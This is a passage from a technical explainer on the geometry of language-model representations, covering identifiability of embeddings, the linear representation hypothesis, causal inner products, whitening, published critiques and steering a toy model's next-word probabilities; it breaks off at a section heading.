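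The 2020 paper also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. It used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly between models. The average correlation is 1 if the two sets of vectors are linear functions of each other. The context embeddings correlated much more strongly between models than the vectors from three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models differ in width and predictions.

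### Models of different width

Suppose again that the toy model has a third coordinate that is zero in all four token vectors. The third coordinate of λ could then be an arbitrarily complicated function of the context without affecting any logit. A model with only two dimensions could give the same probabilities, but no linear map would recover the third coordinate from the two-dimensional model's context embeddings.

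Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different widths. They project the context embeddings and the token differences onto the subspaces that contribute to the dot product, and call the dimension of these subspaces the model's effective complexity. This dimension equals the rank of the table of log-odds against a fixed token. The three-coordinate toy model has an effective complexity of 2.

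A theorem shows that two models with the same vocabulary give identical probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps turn one model's projected vectors into the other's and preserve their dot products. Two such models have the same effective complexity even if their widths differ, so the probabilities determine this number. The parts of their vectors outside the projections need not be related.

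### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Marconato and colleagues use this result to ask which linear patterns in one model must also occur in every other model with the same probabilities. Their main example is relational linearity. Take a text s and a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the query linearly if one matrix B and one vector b give

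λ(s followed by q) = Bλ(s) + b

for every text s. The equation needs to hold only in a subspace that matters for the answers. When it does, a linear classifier can read the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" from λ(s), before the model has seen the question.

If diversity holds, the proof is short. Let the second model's context embeddings be λ̃ = Mλ. Substituting gives

λ̃(s followed by q) = MBM⁻¹λ̃(s) + Mb

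which is again a matrix times λ̃(s) plus a constant vector. So either all models with these probabilities represent the query linearly, or none do. Without diversity, the result still holds if the property involves only the projected parts of the vectors.

Differences between unembedding vectors can stop being parallel without any change in the probabilities. Suppose the toy model's third coordinate is zero in every context embedding this time, and the vector for "reine" is changed to (1, 1, 5). The probabilities stay the same, but "reine" minus "roi" is now (2, 0, 5), at an angle of 68 degrees to "queen" minus "king". The two differences are parallel only in the first two coordinates.

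Yet researchers regularly find parallel differences in plots of the complete vectors, and large distortions of this kind would hide them. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the distortions must be small in practice. This may be because developers happen to choose a width at which diversity holds, or because the training algorithm or architecture makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

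Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested relational linearity in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used four sets of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences and asked each model about the sentences' language, tense, subjectivity or truth. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the model's probabilities for the possible answers from the model's vector for the sentence alone, and evaluated the classifier on held-out sentences.

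Using vectors from the middle layers, the classifier usually predicted the model's own answers about tense and truth. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was about 0.9 or higher in both models. For language, it was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. Subjectivity was a poor test for Gemma, which gave nearly the same answer to every sentence. The classifier predicts the model's answers whether or not they are correct. Llama was poor at identifying subjectivity, but the classifier still predicted its answers with an F1 score of 0.88.

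Changing the answer options in the truth question from "True/False" to "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" made little difference in Llama but a substantial difference in Gemma, especially in early layers. Asking the language question in Italian instead of English lowered the scores in both models.

These results support relational linearity for some queries. However, the theorem concerns the final context embedding, where the fit was often worse than in the middle layers, particularly in Gemma. The definition also puts the whole query after the text, but the researchers put the instruction before the sentence and only a short cue, such as "Truthfulness:", after it. The experiment can't test the all-or-none claim, because Llama and Gemma produce different probabilities.

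### When the probabilities are only close

Two separately trained models never agree exactly. The usual measure of how far one distribution Q is from another distribution P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence from P to Q is zero if the two distributions are equal. If text follows P, the divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with Q instead of P. Two models can be compared by averaging it over contexts. Each token's term is weighted by P(y), so disagreements about tokens that are unlikely under P add little to the total.

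Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions does not guarantee that their vectors are similar. The divergence can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map relates the two models' context embeddings.

Their construction permutes the tokens. Suppose the toy model has four contexts, each with a different word as the correct next token, and each context embedding equals the original vector of its correct word. A second model swaps the vectors of "queen" and "reine" and the embeddings of their contexts. If we then multiply all token vectors in both models by c and leave the context embeddings unchanged, both models give the correct word the same probability in each context. They differ only in which of the other words is least likely.

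| c | Probability of the right word | KL divergence | Distance between the logit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.182 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.069 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

As c grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the context embeddings don't change, and no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's. In the first model, the embeddings for "king" and "reine" add up to zero. A linear map would keep their sum at zero, but in the second model they add up to (0, −2).

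As Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation of the general construction, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.887 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their embeddings never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore also come arbitrarily close to zero loss on a dataset with one correct answer per input and still have unrelated embeddings.

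Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions also differed considerably. Such permutations are also likely in two dimensions, because clusters around a circle have only two neighbours each. With thousands of dimensions, a cluster can be close to many others at once.

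In another experiment they trained 20 small networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane. The wider networks were more similar to one another in both their predictions and their embeddings. So greater capacity may make the vectors more similar even where the KL divergence doesn't guarantee similarity.

### A stricter distance

A guarantee requires taking the unlikely tokens into account. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on differences of log-probabilities, scaled by how much these vary, and take the largest discrepancy over the chosen tokens and contexts. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the vectors (0 means fully similar) is at most 2dε. The bound is loose. At d = 4,096, it is informative only when ε is below about 0.00012, and it was uninformative even for the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models.

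Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. They shift each model's logits to average zero in every context and take the root mean square distance D between the two logit vectors. In the table above, this is the column that grows while the KL divergence shrinks. They prove that

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

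where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the d directions available to them. The guarantee is weak if the model barely uses one of its dimensions.

If no probability in either model falls below some τ, then D² ≤ (4 log² τ / τ) × KL, so a small KL divergence limits D. With 32,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/32,000, so the factor multiplying KL is at least 13.8 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would then allow a D of 117, and the limit is looser for real models because they assign probabilities far below 1/32,000.

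This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The 2026 study trained a teacher to recognise 33 kinds of birds, with embeddings from which a linear classifier could also read an attribute such as crest colour. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the kinds of bird:

| | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on attributes | Correlation with teacher |
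|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student minimising KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student minimising absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student minimising squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 0.03. The student trained on KL divergence recognised birds as well as the others did but lost nearly all the linear information about attributes. The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence than the one trained to minimise it, so part of the gap may come from easier optimisation. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested language models, and they note that matching every logit can make a student copy the teacher's noise about unlikely outputs.

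### Which maps a transformer can realise

The theorems allow any invertible A, but they assume λ(x) can be any function of the context. In a transformer, the final normalisation restricts the values λ(x) can take.

Before applying its gain, RMSNorm puts every context vector on a sphere of radius √d. If the contexts cover this sphere well enough, the only linear maps that keep all the vectors on it are rotations and reflections. A change of coordinates must therefore undo the old gain, rotate or reflect, and apply a new gain. A transformer can implement any such change, because the matrices in its layers can absorb a rotation or reflection of the whole residual stream.

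The matrix A from the worked example isn't of this kind. The toy model's gains are both 0.79, so its context embeddings lie on a circle, and A⁻ᵀ turns this circle into a tilted ellipse. New gains can only produce an ellipse aligned with the axes. But the angles that A produces are still possible. Rotating the stream by 58 degrees clockwise and changing the gains to 0.49 and 1.28 leaves the probabilities unchanged and again gives a cosine of 0.707 between gender and language. In general, a suitable rotation and suitable gains can reproduce the angles that any A produces.

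We can remove this ambiguity by multiplying each token vector by the gain, entry by entry, and treating the normalised vector before the gain as the context embedding. The logits don't change, and the only transformations still possible are rotations and reflections, which preserve angles. In these coordinates, the cosine between gender and language is 0 both before and after the change. Two RMSNorm transformers of the same width must therefore have the same angles if they satisfy diversity, have exactly the same probabilities, and have contexts that cover the sphere. Finlayson and colleagues' ellipsoid of logits contains the same information. The argument depends on knowing the architecture, since a different final step could produce the same probabilities with different angles.

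Weight tying restricts the raw vectors further, because stretching the shared table also stretches the network's input. If the rest of the network adjusts only for a rotation of the residual stream, the shared table can rotate and change its overall scale, both of which preserve angles. Different early layers might still compensate for a stretched input.

The optimiser affects which of the equivalent models training reaches, though it doesn't restrict what a transformer can represent. In the earlier training example, with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent moves the vector for "queen" by (−0.38, −0.76). In the model transformed by A, it moves the vector by (−0.38, −0.38), which corresponds to (0, −0.38) in the original coordinates. The two models therefore make identical predictions before this step and different ones after it. Plain gradient descent treats rotated versions of a model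 alike, but Adam doesn't, because it scales each coordinate separately. The angles between a trained model's vectors can therefore reflect how it was trained as well as what it predicts. For example, the perpendicular concept directions in Jiang and colleagues' theory depend on gradient descent and the starting vectors.

### Probes and displacements

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proposes that any claim about a model's internal vectors should state what kind of object it concerns, how the researchers computed that object, what property they assert, and which changes of coordinates leave the claim true. At a minimum, a claim about the model must remain true under every change of coordinates that the architecture can make without altering its output. For example, in ordinary attention, one can transform a head's queries by any invertible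 matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose without changing the dot products. This can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines are not evidence of what the model computes.

Two vectors of d numbers can transform differently, depending on whether they are displacements or probes. A displacement is the difference between two context embeddings, or a vector added to one. A probe is a vector whose dot product with a context embedding measures some property. If the context embeddings are multiplied by a matrix B, displacements are multiplied by B too, but probes must be multiplied by B⁻ᵀ to give the same dot products. The difference between two unembedding vectors is a probe, because its dot product with the context embedding λ is the log-odds between the two tokens.

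In the original toy model, the probe for gender is (2, 0). The displacement (1, 0) raises the log-odds of the female word by 2 and does not change the log-odds of French against English. After the change of coordinates by A, the probe is still (2, 0), but the displacement with the same effect is (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) in the new coordinates, along the probe, would also raise the log-odds of French against English by 2.

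Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for turning probes into displacements that works in all coordinates sends every probe to zero. An inner product gives a nonzero rule, but that rule works only for changes of coordinates that preserve the inner product. Yao and colleagues criticise studies that compare probes with displacements by cosine, or use probe weights for steering, without stating that they assume an inner product.

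Common measurements also differ in which transformations preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves ranks, spans and canonical correlations. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines and nearest neighbours, and scaling changes lengths. The GPT-2 comparison described above doesn't meet its own standard of invariance, because it first reduced each model's vectors to their principal components, and which components this step keeps depends on the coordinates.

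Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between a trained model's vectors are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of parameters. But they ask researchers to show that such angles recur across training runs before drawing general conclusions from them. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made a related comparison of ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he ranked pairs of contexts by the distance between their next-token distributions, which doesn't depend on internal coordinates. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.61 when he ranked the pairs by the distance between their last-layer vectors.

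## Concepts as directions between unembedding vectors

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents high-level concepts, such as a person's gender or the language of a text, as directions among its internal vectors. Park and colleagues used the softmax formula for next-token probabilities to define this idea precisely. They also proposed a way to measure angles between concept directions that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

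### Defining a concept with word pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about a text that can be changed without changing anything else. For example, a writer can translate a French sentence into English, or make it about a woman instead of a man without changing the language. A binary concept has two values, and they define it by a set of word pairs that differ only in that concept. For the concept male⇒female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress". The arrow sets the order, so female⇒male has the opposite direction.

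One pair isn't enough to identify a concept. "King" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards, and only the other pairs make it clear that the concept is gender.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't change from English to both languages at once.

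### One direction for every pair

A concept W has an unembedding representation γ̄_W if every one of its pairs (y₀, y₁) satisfies

γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = α γ̄_W

where α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. The definition determines the direction of γ̄_W but not its length.

Substituting this into the formula for log-odds proves what Park and colleagues call the measurement theorem:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) = α λ(x)·γ̄_W

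The number λ(x)·γ̄_W therefore predicts which word in each pair has the higher probability. In the toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the gender direction is (1, 0), and both pairs have an α of 2. After "Long live the", λ(x)·γ̄_W is −0.5, so the log-odds are −1 in both languages. If "actress" minus "actor" were (1, 0), that pair would have an α of 1 and log-odds of −0.5.

Real language can't satisfy the definition exactly. Because α is always positive, the definition requires a context that favours the female word in one pair to favour it in every pair. After the word "beauty", "queen" is much more likely than "king", but that is no reason to expect "actress" rather than "actor". Park and colleagues therefore expect the differences in a real model to be only roughly parallel.

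Another common way to find a concept is to train a linear probe on example texts, but the probe can also learn correlations in its training data. If the French texts are disproportionately about men, the probe may use signs of French as evidence that a text is about a man. The direction γ̄_W avoids this because the two words in each pair are in the same language, so subtracting their vectors cancels whatever the vectors share because of that language.

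### The matching direction for contexts

Context embeddings can have concept directions too. Changing the context "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England," makes female words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds between French and English words of the same gender. The embedding representation λ̄_W is a direction shared by all such pairs of contexts. If changing the context from x₀ to x₁ makes W more likely and leaves the probabilities of separable concepts given W unchanged, then λ(x₁) − λ(x₀) must be a positive multiple of λ̄_W.

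The two kinds of direction obey a simple lemma. For every concept Z that is separable from W,

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

The proof applies the measurement theorem to both contexts and subtracts the results. Going from x₀ to x₁ changes the log-odds within a pair for W by α(λ(x₁) − λ(x₀))·γ̄_W, which must be positive. The same expression with γ̄_Z in place of γ̄_W gives the change for Z, which must be zero.

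The converse holds if there are d − 1 concepts separable from W whose directions, together with γ̄_W, span the space. The d − 1 equations then restrict λ̄_W to one line, and the inequality determines which way it points.

The gender displacement in the previous section's toy model is a context direction of this kind. It is (1, 0) in the original coordinates and (1, −1) after the change of coordinates by A. In both coordinate systems, it is perpendicular to the language direction for tokens, which A changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The steering experiments in the next section work by adding such a context direction to a context embedding.

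### The causal inner product

An inner product generalises the dot product to the form ⟨u, v⟩ = u·Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix and u·Mu is positive for every nonzero u. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it is zero for the unembedding directions of any two separable concepts.

Such an M also turns token directions into context directions. The vector Mγ̄_W has a positive dot product with γ̄_W and a dot product of zero with γ̄_Z for every separable Z, so it points in the direction of λ̄_W by the converse of the lemma.

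In principle, one could find M by collecting thousands of separable concepts and solving for a matrix that makes them all perpendicular. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, when W and Z are separable, λ̄_W·γ(y) and λ̄_Z·γ(y) are independent for a token y drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The motivation is that if you learn that such a token is French, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof only needs the two quantities to be uncorrelated. The assumption applies to the list of tokens, and separable concepts may well be correlated in running text.

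Now suppose that d mutually separable concepts have directions that span the space. Scale each direction so that its causal inner product with itself is 1, and make these directions the columns of a matrix G. Then

GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The columns of MG are the context directions. By the assumption, the scores they give to a random token are uncorrelated, so

GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Since GᵀM = G⁻¹, this becomes

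Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ

If D is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. The causal inner product is then ⟨u, v⟩ = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v.

This argument does not determine D. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions perpendicular imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, which leaves d numbers free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and set D to the identity. The d separable concepts are perpendicular for any choice of D, but other angles depend on it. In the toy model, the direction from "king" to "reine" is (1, 1). Its cosine with the gender direction is 0.71 if M is the identity, and 0.89 if M gives the gender coordinate four times as much weight as the other.

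We can test the formula on the toy model before and after the change of coordinates:

| | Original | After A |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, "queen" minus "king" | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Language, "roi" minus "king" | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Cov(γ), by rows | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 1) |
| Cov(γ)⁻¹, by rows | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 2) |
| Ordinary dot product | 0 | 4 |
| Causal inner product | 0 | 0 |

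In the last column, Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender direction (2, 0) is zero. It also turns (2, 0) into (2, −2), which is parallel to the context direction (1, −1).

The agreement holds for any invertible A, because A changes the covariance matrix to A Cov(γ) Aᵀ and

(Au)·(A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v

Two models that satisfy the diversity condition and give identical probabilities therefore agree on every causal inner product, even if their ordinary angles differ.

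Separable concepts are still guaranteed to be at right angles only if the assumption about random tokens holds. If we add "dame" to the toy vocabulary with the same vector as "reine", (1, 1), the cosine between gender and language goes from 0 to −0.17. In a real vocabulary, every word fragment and rare name counts as much in Cov(γ) as "the" does.

An equivalent procedure is to transform the vectors first and then use the ordinary dot product. The procedure subtracts the average unembedding vector from each token vector and multiplies the result by Cov(γ)^(−1/2). This step, known as whitening, gives the token vectors the same variance in every direction. The procedure also multiplies each context embedding by Cov(γ)^(1/2). After both transformations, a concept's two directions coincide.

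### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as verb⇒past tense and noun⇒plural. Others included country⇒capital, frequent⇒infrequent and four pairs of languages. The word lists were short, with 63 pairs for noun⇒plural, 11 for male⇒female and only 4 for pronoun⇒possessive. Every word had to be a single token, which excluded "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some tokens also have a second use that adds noise to their vectors, such as the French word "est", which is also a fragment of the English word "estuary".

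One test of whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction leaves out one pair at a time and averages the differences between the unembedding vectors of the others. It then measures how far the left-out pair's difference extends along this average under the causal inner product, and does the same for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's own pairs aligned with the average much better than the random pairs did.

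The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, studied the part-whole relation in more detail and also found no general direction for it, but they found that the parts of a particular class of objects lie in a coherent subspace. A plausible reason for the lack of a general direction is that an object and its part differ in many other ways, which vary from one kind of object to another.

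The inner products between the 27 directions were mostly close to zero. The larger values formed two blocks, one for the ten verb concepts and one for the four language pairs. Capitalisation was also related to every language pair except French⇒Spanish. This makes sense because German capitalises all nouns, so a pair like "ami" and "Freund" differs in case as well as language.

The values near zero are weak evidence on their own, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016. Shared words could also explain part of the block pattern. Suppose the English, French and German words for each meaning had random vectors of equal length. French minus English and German minus French would still have a cosine of about −0.5 if the two lists used the same French words, because those words' vectors appear in both differences with opposite signs. Repeating the analysis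 with shuffled token vectors would show how much of the pattern comes from shared words.

In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product, like the causal inner product, made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, as expected from Jiang and colleagues' theory of training. But it gave high values between frequent⇒infrequent and many concepts separable from it, and the causal inner product reduced these considerably. In Google's Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not. Park and colleagues suspect that this is because Gemma uses a single table for input and output.

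As a sanity check on its assumption, the paper shows that the context directions of some separable concepts give uncorrelated scores across the vocabulary. This adds no independent evidence. With λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, the covariance of the two scores is λ̄_W·Cov(γ)λ̄_Z = γ̄_W·Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, which is the causal inner product of γ̄_W and γ̄_Z, so the scores are uncorrelated exactly when these two vectors are orthogonal under that inner product.

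The last test used 218 passages from the French Wikipedia and 214 from the Spanish one. The dot product of λ(x) with the French⇒Spanish direction separated the two groups, with negative values for French and positive values for Spanish, while the male⇒female direction did not. The French⇒Spanish direction came from 35 word pairs, without any training on passages. Because a competent model has to favour French words in French text, the measurement theorem would guarantee this result if all the pairs were exactly parallel, but the experiment shows that rough parallelism is enough.

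### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts don't come in word pairs. For example, "dog" names an animal but has no particular non-animal counterpart. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an attribute such as "animal" by the set of all tokens that have it. The paper uses whitened vectors throughout.

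A vector ℓ represents "animal" if adding it to any context embedding makes animal words more likely without changing the odds among animals or among other words. ℓ must therefore have the same dot product with the unembedding vector of every animal word. If its dot product with "dog" were larger than with "cat", adding ℓ would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". All other words also share a single, smaller dot product with ℓ, which can be made zero by choosing a suitable origin. The vector can then have a meaningful length as well as a direction, and Park and colleagues choose the length so that the dot product with each animal word equals ℓ·ℓ.

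For example, suppose the whitened vectors are (2, 2) for "dog", (2, −2) for "eagle" and (0, 0) for "car". The vector for "animal" is (2, 0), which has dot products of 4, 4 and 0 with the three words. The vector for "mammal" is (2, 2), with dot products of 8, 0 and 0. Subtracting the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector gives (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the "animal" vector.

Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is a direction that separates mammals from other animals. Adding the vector for "animal" must not change the odds between those two groups. They represent a concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as the convex hull of its values' vectors.

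They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words, using a method that looks for a direction along which those words differ little from one another but differ clearly from other words. They then projected the other 30% onto the vector, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members had values near 1, and random words had values near 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the values for held-out members also fell to around 0. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

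The dot product of the plant⇒animal direction with an animal word's vector minus a plant word's vector averaged 5.13. With a reptile word's vector minus a mammal word's vector, it averaged −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22 across pairs. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero for most categories with whitening, but not without it.

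The vectors of sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, were also similar, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Park and colleagues present the similarity as a prediction of their theory, but the theorems don't require it. In the example above, the vector for "bird" would be (2, −2), which is perpendicular to the one for "mammal".

### Does whitening create the right angles?

Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that this objection weakened the original claims.

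The critics ran the code from the hierarchy experiments on emotion words and on made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. The plots showed nearly the same right angles and polytopes as those for animals, and so did plots made with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. The critics found the result for emotions especially troubling because they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions.

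A short calculation shows how right angles can arise without meaning. If the vocabulary were no larger than d, whitening would make all the token vectors practically perpendicular to one another. Let s be the squared length of each token vector. Take any N tokens as the parent category and any n of them as the child, and represent each category by its average vector, p for the parent and c for the child. Then

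p·c = s/N and p·p = s/N, so p·(c − p) = 0

The child could be the set "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent could add "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Real vocabularies are much larger than d, so their token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.022, which is close enough to zero for the argument to hold approximately. Polytopes are also unsurprising, because a random vector in so many dimensions almost never lies inside the convex hull of a few others.

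Park, the first author of both papers, replied that the critics had plotted words for joy without estimating a vector for "joy". Using their word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between "sadness" and "joy" and 0.68 between "sadness" and "sadness" minus "joy". We learn little from the second figure, because any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The first is about ten times the typical cosine between random directions, and its positive sign would fit two categories that are both emotions. In this framework, the contrast between joy and sadness is the difference between their vectors, so the vectors don't have to point in opposite directions.

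Park agreed that the original experiments lacked adequate controls, and the revised paper has new ones:

| Vectors and categories | Cosine between parent and child minus parent |
|---|---|
| Real vectors | near 0 |
| Real vectors, random category as the parent | far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | about −0.2 |
| Real vectors, separate 70% samples | near 0 |

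Lee and colleagues point out that the random parent is a poor control. If a random parent r is perpendicular to the child c, then r·(c − r) is −r·r, which is always negative. If r and c also have equal length, the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71. The shuffled vectors with all words support the critics, because they give right angles even for categories that no longer have any meaning.

The separate samples are a better test. Park and colleagues drew 70% of the words independently for each category, so some words in the child's sample were missing from the parent's. In the calculation above, p·c still averages s/N, but p·p rises to s/(0.7N), so p·(c − p) becomes negative. The cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many. Meaningless categories should therefore give a cosine of about −0.2, as the shuffled vectors did. The cosine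 for the real vectors stayed near zero, presumably because the words in a real category share a large component, so different samples have nearly the same average.

The experiments thus show that the words in a category share a direction, which the test on held-out words had already established. They are much weaker evidence that hierarchies have a special geometry. If the children divide up the parent's words, the parent's average vector is the weighted average of the children's. The quantity p·(c − p), averaged over the children with the same weights, is then exactly zero for any arrangement of the words. Only the spread of the individual values around zero could reveal anything about the hierarchy. (Park and colleagues' estimates aren't simple averages, but they note that the two are similar.)

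The criticism is weaker against the LLaMA-2 test with left-out word pairs. The 100,000 random pairs in that test came from the same whitened space, so whitening alone can't explain why the real pairs aligned better.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the hierarchical pattern. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree", for example, occurs more often with "plant" than with "organism". Nava and Wyart study the principal components of word2vec vectors, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. They prove that if the categories form a regular binary tree and co-occurrence falls with distance in the tree, the first component depends only on a word's level in the tree, and later components separate the broadest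 branches first and then finer ones.

In a small hierarchy of organisms, the second component separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors showed the same order. Word2vec shows it too, so a language model can produce this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

Another test recovers the hierarchy without relying on right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a direction for each attribute and counts one concept as a kind of another if it projects strongly onto the other's attributes. When checked against WordNet, this method had F1 scores of up to 77.1 out of 100 in a LLaMA model and 75.6 in Gemma, better than random directions or simple averages. The vectors therefore contain much of the hierarchy.

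Evidence on the causal inner product is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few learned features, on a model's unembedding vectors. The features had coherent meanings only when the researchers whitened the vectors first. The result supports whitening, but it doesn't test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

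*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether whitening helps transfer the directions of the 27 concepts from one language to another in 17 models. Whitening helped in 50.3% of 68 comparisons. Applying the same amounts of stretching in random directions helped in 51.0%, so the particular directions in the covariance matrix made no measurable difference.

However, this may not be a fair test of the theory. The study took its concept vectors from the residual stream but multiplied them by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which is the transformation for token vectors. Context vectors need to be multiplied by the square root itself.

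A second finding from the same study fits the theory better. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly in directions where the token vectors vary a lot, while concept directions in the residual stream lay mostly where those vectors vary little. The formula λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W predicts such a shift because it divides each component of a token direction by the variance along that component.

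Park and colleagues' theorems all concern the vector just before the unembedding matrix, and their estimates work only for concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a different method to study relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, which involve several tokens and earlier layers. According to Lee and colleagues, studies usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, where these theorems don't apply, and nobody has yet explained why they are clearest there.

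Lee and colleagues also argue that researchers usually state the hypothesis too vaguely. The strong version, that all features are linear, is false. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute, because if one feature turns out not to be linear, others still could be. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers name the model, layer, feature and data in each claim, and specify whether they mean that a linear probe can read the feature from the vectors or that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

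At the output layer, a probe along the difference between two words' unembedding vectors measures the log-odds that determine the model's choice between those words, so the information it finds affects the output. In earlier layers, a probe can find information that has no effect on the output.

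## Changing the prediction by moving the context embedding

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a vector to one of its internal vectors. The context embedding is the easiest one to study, because only the unembedding matrix and the softmax come after it. In the toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", λ is (−0.5, −1) after "Long live the". Adding (1, 0) in two equal steps gives these probabilities:

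| Token | λ = (−0.5, −1) | λ = (0, −1) | λ = (0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.644 | 0.440 | 0.237 |
| queen | 0.237 | 0.440 | 0.644 |
| roi | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| reine | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| French words together | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

"King" and "queen" swap probabilities, and so do "roi" and "reine". The total probability of the French words stays the same throughout. This is the ideal result, since the intervention changes only the gender of the next word.

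### The intervention theorem

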